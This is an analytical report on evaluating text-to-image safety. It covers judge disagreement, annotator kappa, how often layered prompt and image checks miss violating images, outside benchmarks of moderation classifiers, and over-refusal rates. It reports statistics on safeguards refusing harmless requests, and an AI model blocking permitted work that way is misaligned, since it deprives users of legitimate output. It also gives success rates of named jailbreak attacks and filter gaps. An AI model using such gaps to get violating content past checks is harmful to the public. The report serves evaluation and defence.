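On FLUX, Gemma counted nearly 50 times as many successful attacks as SafeSearch. Ma and colleagues explain that SafeSearch flags images cautiously and covers few categories, mainly adult content and violence. The narrow coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is also wide for violence, which SafeSearch does cover. On the commercial API, the attack success rate for violence was 48.0% when judged by Gemma, 39.0% by LLaVA Guard and 1.7% by SafeSearch.

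Success rates measured with Gemma and LLaVA Guard look fairly close on average, but they can differ sharply within a single category. For self-harm on the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, AdvPIE's success rate was 33.1% with Gemma as the judge and 6.1% with LLaVA Guard.

The choice of judge can also change which attack ranks highest. For sexual content on the commercial API, ART had a success rate of 31.5% and another attack, Groot, 18.5% when Gemma was the judge. With LLaVA Guard as the judge, Groot was ahead, 34.0% to 28.5%. AdvPIE had the highest average success rate on this API under all three judges, but on sexual content it ranked below both ART and Groot under Gemma and LLaVA Guard.

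Some categories are very broad. The definition of political content includes elections and protests, and the definition of public health includes vaccination, so a judge could follow the definitions and still flag a picture that few people would call harmful. But breadth alone doesn't explain the high rates. AdvPIE's average rate on the commercial API, as judged by Gemma, would still be about 52% without the four least clearly harmful categories (deception, politics, public health and spam).

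### When people disagree about the picture

All these comparisons treat human labels as the truth, but they are measurements too, and two people often label the same picture differently. Researchers usually report agreement as a kappa statistic, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Fleiss' kappa, which works for any number of annotators, compares observed agreement with chance agreement. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave an image the same label, averaged over the images. Chance agreement is the share expected if annotators assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

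Kharlapenko and colleagues had three or four annotators label most images. The annotators' kappa for nudity was 0.46 to 0.57, depending on the product. On DALL·E 3, kappa was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. If, for example, 60% of all labels were "no or weak violation", 15% "borderline" and 25% "explicit", two annotators would agree by chance on 0.6² + 0.15² + 0.25², or about 44%, of images. A kappa of 0.57 would then mean that they agreed on 76% of images, and a kappa of 0.24 that they agreed on only 58%.

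The annotators in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reached 0.786, but they had an easier task. They labelled a random sample of images as either "safe" or "unsafe", while Kharlapenko and colleagues used three labels and deliberately included many doubtful images.

The researchers also gave their annotators very little guidance, with no detailed criteria or examples, while Gemini worked from detailed written criteria. Some of Gemini's "errors" may therefore be images where the written criteria and the annotators' own judgment differ. The researchers attribute part of the lower precision in categories other than nudity to ambiguous labels.

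In a comparison of judges on 582 labelled images of sexual content, Gemini disagreed with the human majority on about 113 images and GPT-4.1-mini on about 96. The two models agreed with each other on 84% of the images, which implies that both contradicted the majority on nearly 60. If their errors had been independent, the number would have been about 18. Either the models share blind spots, which would make a second model a poor check on the first, or the majority label was wrong or arguable on some of those images, which would make the measured precision too low.

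The rule for combining annotators' labels matters as much as the choice of judge. In Ma and colleagues' human review of AdvPIE on FLUX, three annotators judged each prompt-image pair, and the success rate by majority vote was 11.0%. It would have been 37.0% if one vote for success were enough, and 2.0% if all three were required. If each annotator simply labeled a pair a success or a failure, these figures imply a kappa of only about 0.16, and those for the other three open generators imply 0.18 to 0.27. The annotators had discussed examples beforehand to set a common standard.

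A "true positive" in such a study is an image that most of a small panel would call a violation. This definition is reasonable, but it treats a two-to-one split like a unanimous verdict, and a different panel could reverse many close decisions. Reporting results under more than one voting rule, as Ma and colleagues do, at least shows how much of a success rate depends on contested images. A tester can also compare each annotator with the majority of the others. If annotators reach only 60% precision on that test, a judge with 50% precision is not far below human performance.

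Written guidelines can reduce disagreement, but someone still has to check that different people apply them the same way. For *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a study of judges for language models, the first author wrote a guideline after a pilot, then labelled all 1,040 responses without changing it. This keeps the standard from drifting, but one person's labels can't show where others would disagree.

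The evaluation was also not independent. Kharlapenko and colleagues work for a company, White Circle, and their own team labelled the images used to measure both the judge's accuracy and RISE's final success rates. A broad reading of "explicit" would have raised their method's success rates. They have good reason to withhold the violating images, but outsiders can't relabel them as a result. They plan to release the judge's criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury, which would let another team repeat the calibration on new images with its own annotators.

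## How much harmful output do the moderation layers stop?

Once a judge has decided which images violate policy, a developer can check how many each layer of the product would have stopped. OpenAI has published such results in detail twice, for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and for Images 2.5 in September.

For Images 2.0, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce violating images, and its automated grader judged 685 of the resulting images to be violating. OpenAI then worked out, for each of the 685, whether the prompt check would have stopped the request and whether the image check would have stopped the picture. Since both checks gave a verdict on every violating image, the published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

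| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

At least one check caught 658 of the 685, a combined recall of 96.1%. The other 27 would have reached the user. As a share of everything generated, that is

unsafe output = violating share × miss rate = 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.87%.

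OpenAI instead reports this as 99.1% "safe output". But 78% of the images were harmless before any moderation, so a product with no checks would have scored 78% on this test, and higher with milder prompts. The miss rate is therefore a better measure of the checks than the safe-output figure, though it also depends on the prompts.

The 27 images are the ones on which the grader disagreed with both checks, so any false alarms by the grader are likely to be among them. Missed violations are harder to find, because a violating image that the grader and both checks all missed would be among the 2,427 that the grader passed as harmless.

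### Lower recall, same result

OpenAI ran the same prompts through thinking mode, in which the model reasons before generating an image. The first run produced too few violating images to measure recall, so OpenAI ran the prompts again.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
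| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Unsafe output, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The miss rate is about three times as high in thinking mode (12.5% against 3.9%), but the violating share is less than a third as large, so the share of images that are both violating and missed is almost unchanged. Comparing the modes on recall or violating share alone would therefore be misleading. OpenAI describes thinking mode as improving safety "in a different way", by producing fewer bad images.

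Thinking mode made far fewer violating images than standard mode, but almost as many got past the checks. Scaled to 3,112 images, it made about 208 violating images, of which about 26 went undetected, while standard mode made 685, of which 27 went undetected. Nearly all of the reduction was in images that the checks would have caught anyway. If the checks had kept their standard-mode recall of 96.1%, only about 18 of the 6,944 thinking-mode images would have been violating and undetected, rather than 58.

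The model's reasoning and the checks are probably good at stopping the same requests. Blatant requests are easy for the model to recognise and redirect, and easy for the prompt check to block. Once the model has dealt with these, the remaining violating images come mostly from subtler requests, which would explain why the prompt check's recall fell so far. Thinking mode may also create new kinds of violating image, since it can search the web and draws in more detail. The published totals can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a large improvement in the generator added almost nothing to the protection the checks already provided on this test.

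### Do the two checks miss the same images?

If the two checks in standard mode failed independently, the share of violating images that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

(87/685) × (156/685) = 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%, or about 20 images.

The actual number of violating images that passed both checks was 27. In the product, the prompt check runs first, so the image check receives only images whose prompts passed. It missed 17% of the 156 violating images in that group, compared with 11% of the 529 whose prompts the prompt check would have blocked. Images that one check misses are somewhat harder for the other to catch.

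The evidence that the checks overlap is weak. If they were independent, a departure this large would still occur about one time in 20. In thinking mode, there were 58 joint misses, compared with about 56 expected under independence, which is no evidence of a link. The overlap between the model's reasoning and the checks is much clearer than the overlap between the checks themselves.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a far stronger link between filters. The study collected 6,432 prompts, across 14 categories, that had each produced a risky image on a modern open generator. It ran these prompts on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, with and without four filters, generating two images per prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one risky image got through, averaged over the categories.

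| Filter | Risky image gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Keyword list (reads the prompt) | 11.9% |
| Text classifier (reads the prompt) | about 25% |
| Nudity classifier (looks at the image) | 66.2% |
| Q16 (looks at the image) | 51.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% |

If the four filters failed independently, only about 2% of prompts would get a risky image past all of them. The real figure is more than four times that. Three extra filters brought the rate down from 11.9% to 8.9%, a small return for the work. (The row for the text classifier contains at least one error. Its printed average of 17.0% doesn't match its own categories, which average about 25%, and for weapons it appears to let less through by itself than all four filters do together. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that row. The other three filters alone, if independent, would let through about 6.4%.)

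The results by category show that the filters had similar gaps because their designers had similar ideas of what to look for. For explicit pornography, which several of the filters target, the combination reduced the rate from 97.6% to zero. For a mixed category of disturbing images, it reduced the rate from 78.9% to 26.2%, and the nudity classifier alone had no effect.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) had already found the same problem with hateful images. The older classifier Q16 missed 30.6% of them, and GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best vision model, missed 14.4%. Although the two models work very differently, both missed the same 58 hateful images, including some with well-known neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols.

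### What one more layer would add

Suppose that each layer misses 17% of violating images on average. In one version of the product every image is equally hard. In the other, nine images in ten are easy, and each layer misses 10% of them, while the tenth is hard, and each layer misses it 80% of the time. The average is 17% in both versions, but extra layers have very different effects:

| Layers | Missed by all, if every image is equally hard | Missed by all, if one in ten is hard |
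|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 4.1% |

If a tenth of violating images are hard to detect, most of the benefit of adding layers comes from the second one. After that, nearly all the images that get through are hard ones, and going from two layers to four stops less than half of those that remain. A developer who multiplied the layers' miss rates would expect four layers to miss fewer than one violating image in 1,000, but they would actually miss one in 24.

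A new layer's value depends on its recall on the violating images that the existing layers miss, and its recall on all violating images is a poor guide to that. If OpenAI added a third check with the same 77% recall as the prompt check, and its errors were independent of the others, the 27 misses would fall to about six. If it missed every image that the existing checks miss, there would still be 27. Twenty-seven images are also too few to measure this recall precisely. If the new check caught 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to 69%. For a more precise estimate, a developer would have to generate many more violating images and test the new layer on the ones that get through the existing layers.

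The same reasoning helps when deciding which check to remove. In the Images 2.0 test, removing the prompt check, which looks like the weaker of the two, would raise the number of misses from 27 to 87. Removing the image check would raise it to 156.

### Images 2.5 and the second test

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested two models, Sunburst and Flare, and reran Images 2.0 as a baseline. Each prompt had one of three outcomes.

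| | Safe image | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Both new models produced significantly more safe images than Images 2.0 and needed significantly fewer blocks. Neither difference in the last column is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits this design because every model received the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts whose outcomes differed between two models and measures whether they changed in one direction more often than chance would explain. Few prompts led to an unsafe image on any model, so few could change. Sunburst's rate of unsafe images is a third lower than that of Images 2.0, and the improvement may well be real, but the prompt set was too small to establish it.

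The problem of small numbers is clearer in the breakdown by policy. For sexual content, the rate of unsafe images shown fell from 2.07% on Images 2.0 to 0.52% on Sunburst. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts, but the smallest set that fits those percentages has 193, and in a set that size the fourfold drop would be from four images to one. For extremism, Sunburst showed no unsafe images. The smallest set that fits the percentages there has 39 prompts, and finding no unsafe images in 39 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

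The same figures can be split into a violating share and a recall for each policy. These are Sunburst's:

| Policy | Violating share | Caught | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89.6% | 99% | 0.52% |
| Abuse | 27.1% | 94% | 1.69% |
| Self-harm | 23.4% | 95% | 1.13% |
| Violence and gore | 16.9% | 96% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 15.4% | 100% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing | 13.1% | 78% | 2.86% |
| Hate | 12.3% | 97% | 0.36% |
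| Political | 9.6% | 96% | 0.35% |

The generator produced unsafe images about seven times as often for sexual prompts as for prompts about wrongdoing (OpenAI's category for violent and nonviolent crime). But unsafe images were shown more than five times as often for wrongdoing, because the checks caught nearly all the sexual images and missed more than a fifth of the wrongdoing ones. It is probably harder to judge whether a picture assists a crime than whether it shows nudity, since the answer often depends on the information the picture contains. A developer with these results would work on the generator to reduce blocks for sexual content, and on the checks to reduce misses for wrongdoing.

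The violating share and recall in the two middle columns may be too high. OpenAI defines the blocked group as cases where the moderation stack blocked "the adversarial prompt" and showed no image, but some of those prompts might otherwise have produced harmless pictures. This would not affect the share of unsafe images shown.

### Two scores for the same product

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again as a baseline for Images 2.5. In that test, the only one that included both products, Images 2.0 let through 1.64% and Images 2.5 let through 1.09%. Images 2.0 had let through 0.87% in its own earlier test, so comparing that figure with the 1.09% would make Images 2.5 look worse.

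Most of the difference between the two scores comes from the miss rate, which rose from 3.9% in the first test to 6.6% in the second. The violating share rose only slightly, from 22.0% to 24.7%. Chance in the first test alone doesn't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval around that test's score of 0.87% runs from about 0.6% to 1.3%.

There are several other candidates. OpenAI describes both sets of prompts in the same words but never states that they are the same prompts, and even a few more about wrongdoing would raise the miss rate. The first test counted images and gave each check credit for any violating image it would have caught, while the second sorted prompts by what finally happened to them. The first used the consensus of ten judgements by a grader, and the second refers only to automated labels, which OpenAI concedes may contain errors. OpenAI also may have changed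 the safeguards around Images 2.0 in the five months between the tests, and it doesn't specify whether the baseline ran in standard or thinking mode. (The violating share of 24.7% looks much more like standard mode.)

At rates this low, a small change in grading can nearly double the score. If the grader in the first test had marked 24 more of the 2,427 "harmless" images (about 1%) as violating, and both checks had passed them, the result would have risen from 27 of 3,112 (0.87%) to 51 (1.64%).

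### Moderation classifiers tested by outsiders

Outsiders can't test OpenAI's checks one at a time because the checks are part of its product. But they can test the classifiers that companies offer to other developers, and these classifiers do much worse.

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) generated images with five open models whose external filters they had switched off. Eight people labelled 1,500 of the images, with at least four votes on each. The researchers then compared the labels with the outputs of three classifiers at a threshold of 0.5: Google's open model ShieldGemma, Amazon's commercial service Rekognition, and OpenAI's Moderation API. The study reports recall, precision and AUC. The false positive rates below are calculated from those figures and the number of violating images.

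| Content | Classifier | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | ShieldGemma | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| | OpenAI | 30% | 0.1% | 92% |
| | Rekognition | 71% | 5% | 83% |
| Violence | ShieldGemma | 37% | 13% | 79% |
| | OpenAI | 69% | 3% | 94% |
| | Rekognition | 63% | 2% | 81% |
| Self-harm | ShieldGemma | 59% | 38% | 68% |
| | OpenAI | 15% | 0.1% | 95% |
| | Rekognition | 65% | 20% | 71% |

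OpenAI's classifier caught only 15% of the self-harm images, but its AUC of 95% shows that its scores separated these from harmless images well. The threshold was too high for this purpose, and a developer could catch far more by lowering it. Changing the threshold would not fix ShieldGemma's performance on sexual content, where it flagged harmless images slightly more often than violating ones. This result is so odd for a model built to detect sexual images that someone should rule out a fault in the setup before relying on it.

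All three classifiers performed at or slightly below chance on harmful stereotypes, with AUCs from 46% to 49%. ShieldGemma did best on hate speech, with an AUC of 64%. Neither ShieldGemma nor OpenAI's classifier has a category for stereotypes or hate speech in this study, so the researchers used the highest score in any category. The results fairly describe what a developer would get, but they hardly test the classifiers on something they were meant to do.

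Recall is low partly because the researchers defined harm broadly. They counted even "mild" images as violating, including some that are merely suggestive. When they counted mild images as safe, OpenAI's recall rose from 30% to 44% for sexual content and from 69% to 78% for violence, but only to 20% for self-harm.

Recall also seems to vary enormously between generators. The researchers used OpenAI's classifier to estimate how often each generator produced sexual images across their full collection, on the grounds that its flags were almost always right. The people who labelled the sample got a very different picture:

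| Generator | Sexual, according to people | Sexual, according to OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 66% | 10.4% |
| AbsoluteReality | 54% | 45.8% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 50% | 32.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36% | 10.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32% | 10.6% |

Both columns refer to images from sexual prompts. FLUX comes first in one column and ties for last in the other, although Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe the classifier's results as consistent with the human ones. The human figures include mild images, and FLUX may have produced more of those. They also come from only 50 images per generator, but a gap between 66% and 10% is too wide to be sampling error. A developer who measures a classifier's recall on one generator can't assume it will be the same on another.

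### How far the benchmarks agree

Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, tested image classifiers on a larger set, with 5,439 violating and 6,000 harmless images from ten generators.

| Image classifier | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 4% | 0.3% | 50% |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 21% | 0.1% | 70% |
| Q16 | 41% | 6% | 77% |
| LlavaGuard | 45% | 4% | 70% |
| MultiHeaded | 54% | 4% | 87% |
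| GPT-4o | 86% | 3% | 92% |

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model given a description of what to look for, did far better than every specialised classifier. Its TPR is close to the 87% that OpenAI reports for the image check in Images 2.0, which is also a multimodal model, trained to reason about policy. Because the test sets differ, the similarity is only weak evidence that OpenAI's figure is accurate.

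The 4% for OpenAI's Moderation API is harder to reconcile with other results. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured recall of 15% to 69% for the three kinds of harm it covers. It also agreed with people more than the other classifiers did in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, though a classifier can have high agreement and still have low recall. Coverage explains only part of the gap. The prompts behind Jin and colleagues' images also asked for disinformation and copyrighted characters, which the service doesn't look for. But sexual and violent prompts made up about a quarter of the collection, and at the recall Giakoumoglou and colleagues found, those two categories alone would have brought the total to roughly 11%. OpenAI may have updated the service between the tests, or the teams may have read its output differently.

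Jin and colleagues also tested prompt classifiers. OpenAI's service caught 44% of the harmful prompts and flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, with an AUC of 93%, so its default threshold for blocking was again high. It caught 70% of the sexual prompts and 5% of those involving copyright. GPT-4o caught 91% of the harmful prompts, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones, so it would be unusable as a prompt check without further instructions.

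The choice of prompts matters as much here as the choice of images. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a popular set of supposedly harmful prompts, 36% turned out to be safe or irrelevant. Under the original labels, a classifier that sensibly passed those prompts would have had lower measured recall.

A classifier's catch rate on one kind of attack is a poor guide to its catch rate on others. GPT-4o-mini caught 98.5% of the prompts from an attack called MMA. Jin and colleagues then combined GPT-4o-mini with the MultiHeaded image classifier and tried five attacks on seven open generators. Prompts from two of the attacks, PGJ and DACA, got past both checks about half the time or more. Most of the images that got through were harmless, and no attack succeeded with more than 8.25% of its prompts on any generator.

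In 2024, Qu and colleagues' *UnsafeBench* compared eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, both real photographs and AI-generated ones. The best, GPT-4V, had an overall F1 score of 71%. (F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are.) Several classifiers trained on photographs did worse on generated images. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter had an F1 score of 83% on sexual photographs and 73% on AI-generated sexual images. Qu and colleagues traced part of the problem to painterly styles and grid layouts, both common among generated images. They confirmed this by converting photographs into those formats, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy. Developers who use a classifier trained on photographs to moderate generated images should expect it to be less accurate on them.

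### What Google publishes

Google's published documents for its image generators have no comparable figures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) covers Nano Banana Pro, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) covers Nano Banana 2. Both list human red-teaming, automated evaluations and safety filtering, and give detailed scores for image quality, but neither gives a violating share, a recall or a rate of unsafe output. The same is true of *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), on a video generator, says the company also used automated red-teaming to test the model "at scale", but gives no results.

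OpenAI does not always publish its figures either. It built a set of 772 images to test whether Images 2.0 would block pictures that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it reports only that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text safeguards.

Outside tests of Google's products fill the gap only partly. Kharlapenko and colleagues' success rates on Nano Banana 2 measure how often a determined attacker gets one kind of image at a time, so they can't replace a layer-by-layer test. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, asked Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 of them, and it produced all 30 pictures on the first attempt. But the content rules that Google DeepMind lists for the model cover sexual content, hate, harassment, dangerous content and bad medical advice, not political falsehoods. Google forbids misinformation in a separate policy on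 how people may use its AI. The filters may have worked as designed on most of the 30 requests, because they weren't set up to block that kind of picture.

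## How often is harmless content blocked?

OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 counted every blocked image as safe output, so a product that refused every request would have scored 100%, compared with 99.1% for the real product. In the later test of Images 2.5, a product that refused every request would have shown no unsafe images, and the only sign of overblocking would have been its score of zero for safe images.

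Neither test can measure the false positive rate in ordinary use, because every prompt was hostile. In the Images 2.0 test, the grader labeled 2,427 images harmless. OpenAI could have counted how many of these its checks would have blocked, but it published no such count, and neither system card gives a false positive rate. Even that count would have been a poor guide to everyday use, because harmless images made from hostile prompts are often close to breaking the rules. Most people ask for things like logos and birthday invitations, which a classifier should be much less likely to block.

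A developer therefore needs two sets of harmless test requests. The first is a random sample of ordinary requests, which shows how often the product blocks harmless requests overall. This sample will contain few requests from medical illustrators, war historians or horror artists, who probably get most of the false alarms, so the second set has to consist of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

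### Scoring both kinds of error

OpenAI published scores for both kinds of error when it released the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025. The not_unsafe score measures how often the product avoids output that violates policy, and not_overrefuse measures how often it avoids refusing requests that policy allows. OpenAI reported both scores for three sets of prompts, first with only prompt and image blocking turned on, then with the chat model's own refusals added.

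| Prompts | Safeguards | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | Blocking only | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| | Blocking and chat refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Automated red-teaming | Blocking only | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| | Blocking and chat refusals | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Blocking only | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| | Blocking and chat refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

On the human red-teaming prompts, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. A test that measured only unsafe output would have missed the rise in over-refusal.

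With all the safeguards on, the over-refusal rate was 14.4% on the human red-teaming prompts and 0.7% on the real-world ones. The lower figure is the better guide to daily use, but it covers only text prompts, and the product also accepts uploaded photographs. OpenAI drew the real-world prompts from across its safety categories. If that left out requests unrelated to any of them, the rate across all traffic would be lower.

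The unsafe scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't specify their denominator. If not_unsafe covered all requests, nearly 7% of the real-world ones would have ended in a violating image, which is hard to believe. It more likely covers only requests that ought to fail, as in OpenAI's later evaluation of its video generator, Sora 2. (The scores can't be simple counts of examples either. For instructions for illicit activities, OpenAI reports 99.9% on a set of 25, where a single failure would have brought the score down to 96%. Repeated runs or partial credit would explain it.)

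The chat model's refusals increased over-refusal most for violent, abusive or hateful imagery. On 1,266 human red-teaming examples, they lowered unsafe output from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised the share of permitted requests blocked from 8.3% to 20.5% in the finished product. For erotic content, over-refusal rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%. The difference is probably due to OpenAI's rules on violence and hate, which depend heavily on context. They generally allow violence in fiction and hateful symbols in critical or educational settings, so the chat model has to infer each picture's purpose.

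What counts as over-refusal also depends on the policy. At launch, OpenAI had the generator refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, so those refusals don't count against not_overrefuse, even when the picture would be harmless. Once OpenAI loosened its policy to allow pictures of adult public figures, refusing a harmless one became over-refusal.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) more precisely defines not_unsafe as recall on unsafe content and not_overrefuse as how well the safeguards avoid blocking harmless content, which makes it 100% minus the FPR. OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts from red-teaming and ran them through a version of the model that complies with any request. It graded the resulting videos and tested the production safeguards on them.

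| Category | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content, no likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

For self-harm, the safeguards missed only 0.3% of the violating videos and wrongly blocked 5.4% of the harmless ones, which looks like a deliberately low threshold for blocking. But thresholds don't explain all the differences between categories, because some kinds of content are easier to classify. The safeguards made both kinds of error less often for sexual content with a real person's likeness than without one, and more often for violence than for extremism. Since all the prompts came from red-teaming, these false positive rates come from harmless videos made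 in response to difficult requests, and the rates for ordinary users should be lower.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Outside researchers can't sample a company's traffic, so they have to write borderline harmless prompts themselves. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built 4,600 of them in nine categories for *OVERT*. They took existing harmless questions that language models tend to refuse and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into image descriptions. The questions about violence and discrimination were too mild to provoke refusals, so Gemini wrote new prompts for those categories from a template.

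Some conversions turned harmless questions into harmful prompts. For example, a question about how forgery works became a request to show someone forging the signature on a cheque. Gemini therefore checked every prompt and discarded those it labelled harmful. Because Gemini had also written the prompts, people labelled 100 from each category, and in every category they judged more than 92% of the prompts Gemini had passed to be harmless. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, sent each remaining prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, an open model unrelated to the products under test, and kept only the prompts it refused often enough. Finally, Gemini rewrote a sample of the harmless prompts into 1,785 harmful counterparts.

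Cheng and colleagues tested five systems, all now old. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three vision-language models classified the image as harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
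| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

The 51.7% does not mean that ChatGPT refused half of all harmless requests for pictures. The researchers chose prompts that another model had already refused, so the rate describes the hardest harmless requests they could find. It is useful for comparing systems and for finding the subjects on which a system is too cautious. FLUX1.1 Pro, for instance, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence and 3.0% of those about public information on organisations. (The researchers had set its tolerance for risky content to the lowest level.)

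A developer with a better classifier can make an image generator safer and also reduce its refusals of harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal and call this a fundamental trade-off, but their table supports a weaker conclusion. DALL·E 3's API refused fewer harmless prompts than either Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and gave more safe responses to harmful ones. Ranking the five systems by the averages in the table gives a correlation of 0.7, and that depends partly on Stable Diffusion, which refused almost nothing.

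The difference between the two versions of DALL·E 3 looks more like a real trade-off. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both used the same filters, with stricter settings in ChatGPT. If so, the stricter settings raised safe responses by 15 percentage points and refusals of harmless prompts by 33 points.

Some systems refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than their harmful counterparts. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, a gap too large to be chance. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% and 67%, but with only 100 prompts of each kind, that difference could be chance. In one pair, a system refused a video-game scene about drug smuggling but accepted a realistic scene of smugglers planning their routes. Changing the threshold won't fix a filter that behaves this way, because it is reacting to something other than harm.

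Some refusals in the harmless set were correct, because a harmless prompt can produce a violating image, which is the failure that *ART* searches for. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated images for nearly every prompt, and the panel of models judged the results harmful for 10.8% of the harmless prompts and 22% of those about copyright. Some of these verdicts may be false alarms.

Refusal rates also miss requests that the product accepts but doesn't fulfil. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini reword the harmless prompts to make refusal less likely. For illegal activities, DALL·E 3's refusals in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, so the drop in refusals overstates the improvement. The same problem could affect Images 2.0's thinking mode if it redirects harmless requests as it does hostile ones, because the user would get a tamer image than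 they asked for and no refusal would be recorded. A test of over-refusal should therefore also check whether the picture matches the original request.

### Ten million requests

Suppose a product receives 10 million requests, 0.1% of which violate policy. Its checks have a true positive rate (TPR) of 96%, close to the combined recall of the checks in Images 2.0, and an FPR of 1%.

| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
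|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,600 | 99,900 | 109,500 |
| Not blocked | 400 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The product blocks more than ten harmless requests for every violating one, so its precision is about 9%. Catching the 400 violations it misses would barely change that. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 49% and prevent about 90,000 harmless requests from being blocked. At the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reported in November 2026, each tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate would mean about 4 million harmless images blocked per week.

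False alarms also add up for individual users, just as repeated attempts add up for an attacker. If each harmless request had an independent 1% chance of being blocked, someone who made 50 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one block. In practice, blocks will cluster, so most people will never see one while a few see them often.

The table also shows why the two errors need different tests. A developer can estimate the FPR by reviewing only blocked requests, because nearly all requests are harmless and so

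FPR ≈ share of requests blocked × (1 − precision).

Here, 1.095% of requests are blocked and 91% of those blocks are harmless, so about 1.0% of requests are harmless but blocked. Reviewing 500 randomly chosen blocks would narrow that estimate to between about 0.97% and 1.03%. Finding missed violations in live traffic is far harder. Only about one unblocked request in 25,000 is a violation, so a reviewer might well check 10,000 and find none. Hostile test sets make violations common enough to measure misses, but live traffic is better for counting false alarms.

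When the product blocks a prompt before generating an image, reviewers have no image to judge. They can judge the request alone, or the developer can generate the image internally and check whether it would have broken policy. The Stable Diffusion results suggest that these two methods can give different answers.

### Precision in live traffic

Public estimates of a classifier's precision on live content are rare, but one exists for the child sexual abuse material (CSAM) classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026. The classifier screens images of all kinds, including photographs, not just the output of image generators. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI estimated from user uploads that the classifier raises 48% fewer flags than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive images.

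If the new classifier finds the same abusive images with 52% as many flags, those images made up at most 52% of the older tool's flags, so at least 48% were false alarms. False alarms must also have fallen by a larger percentage than total flags. For example, if one in ten of the older tool's flags was correct, false alarms fell by 53%, and if four in ten were correct, they fell by 80%.

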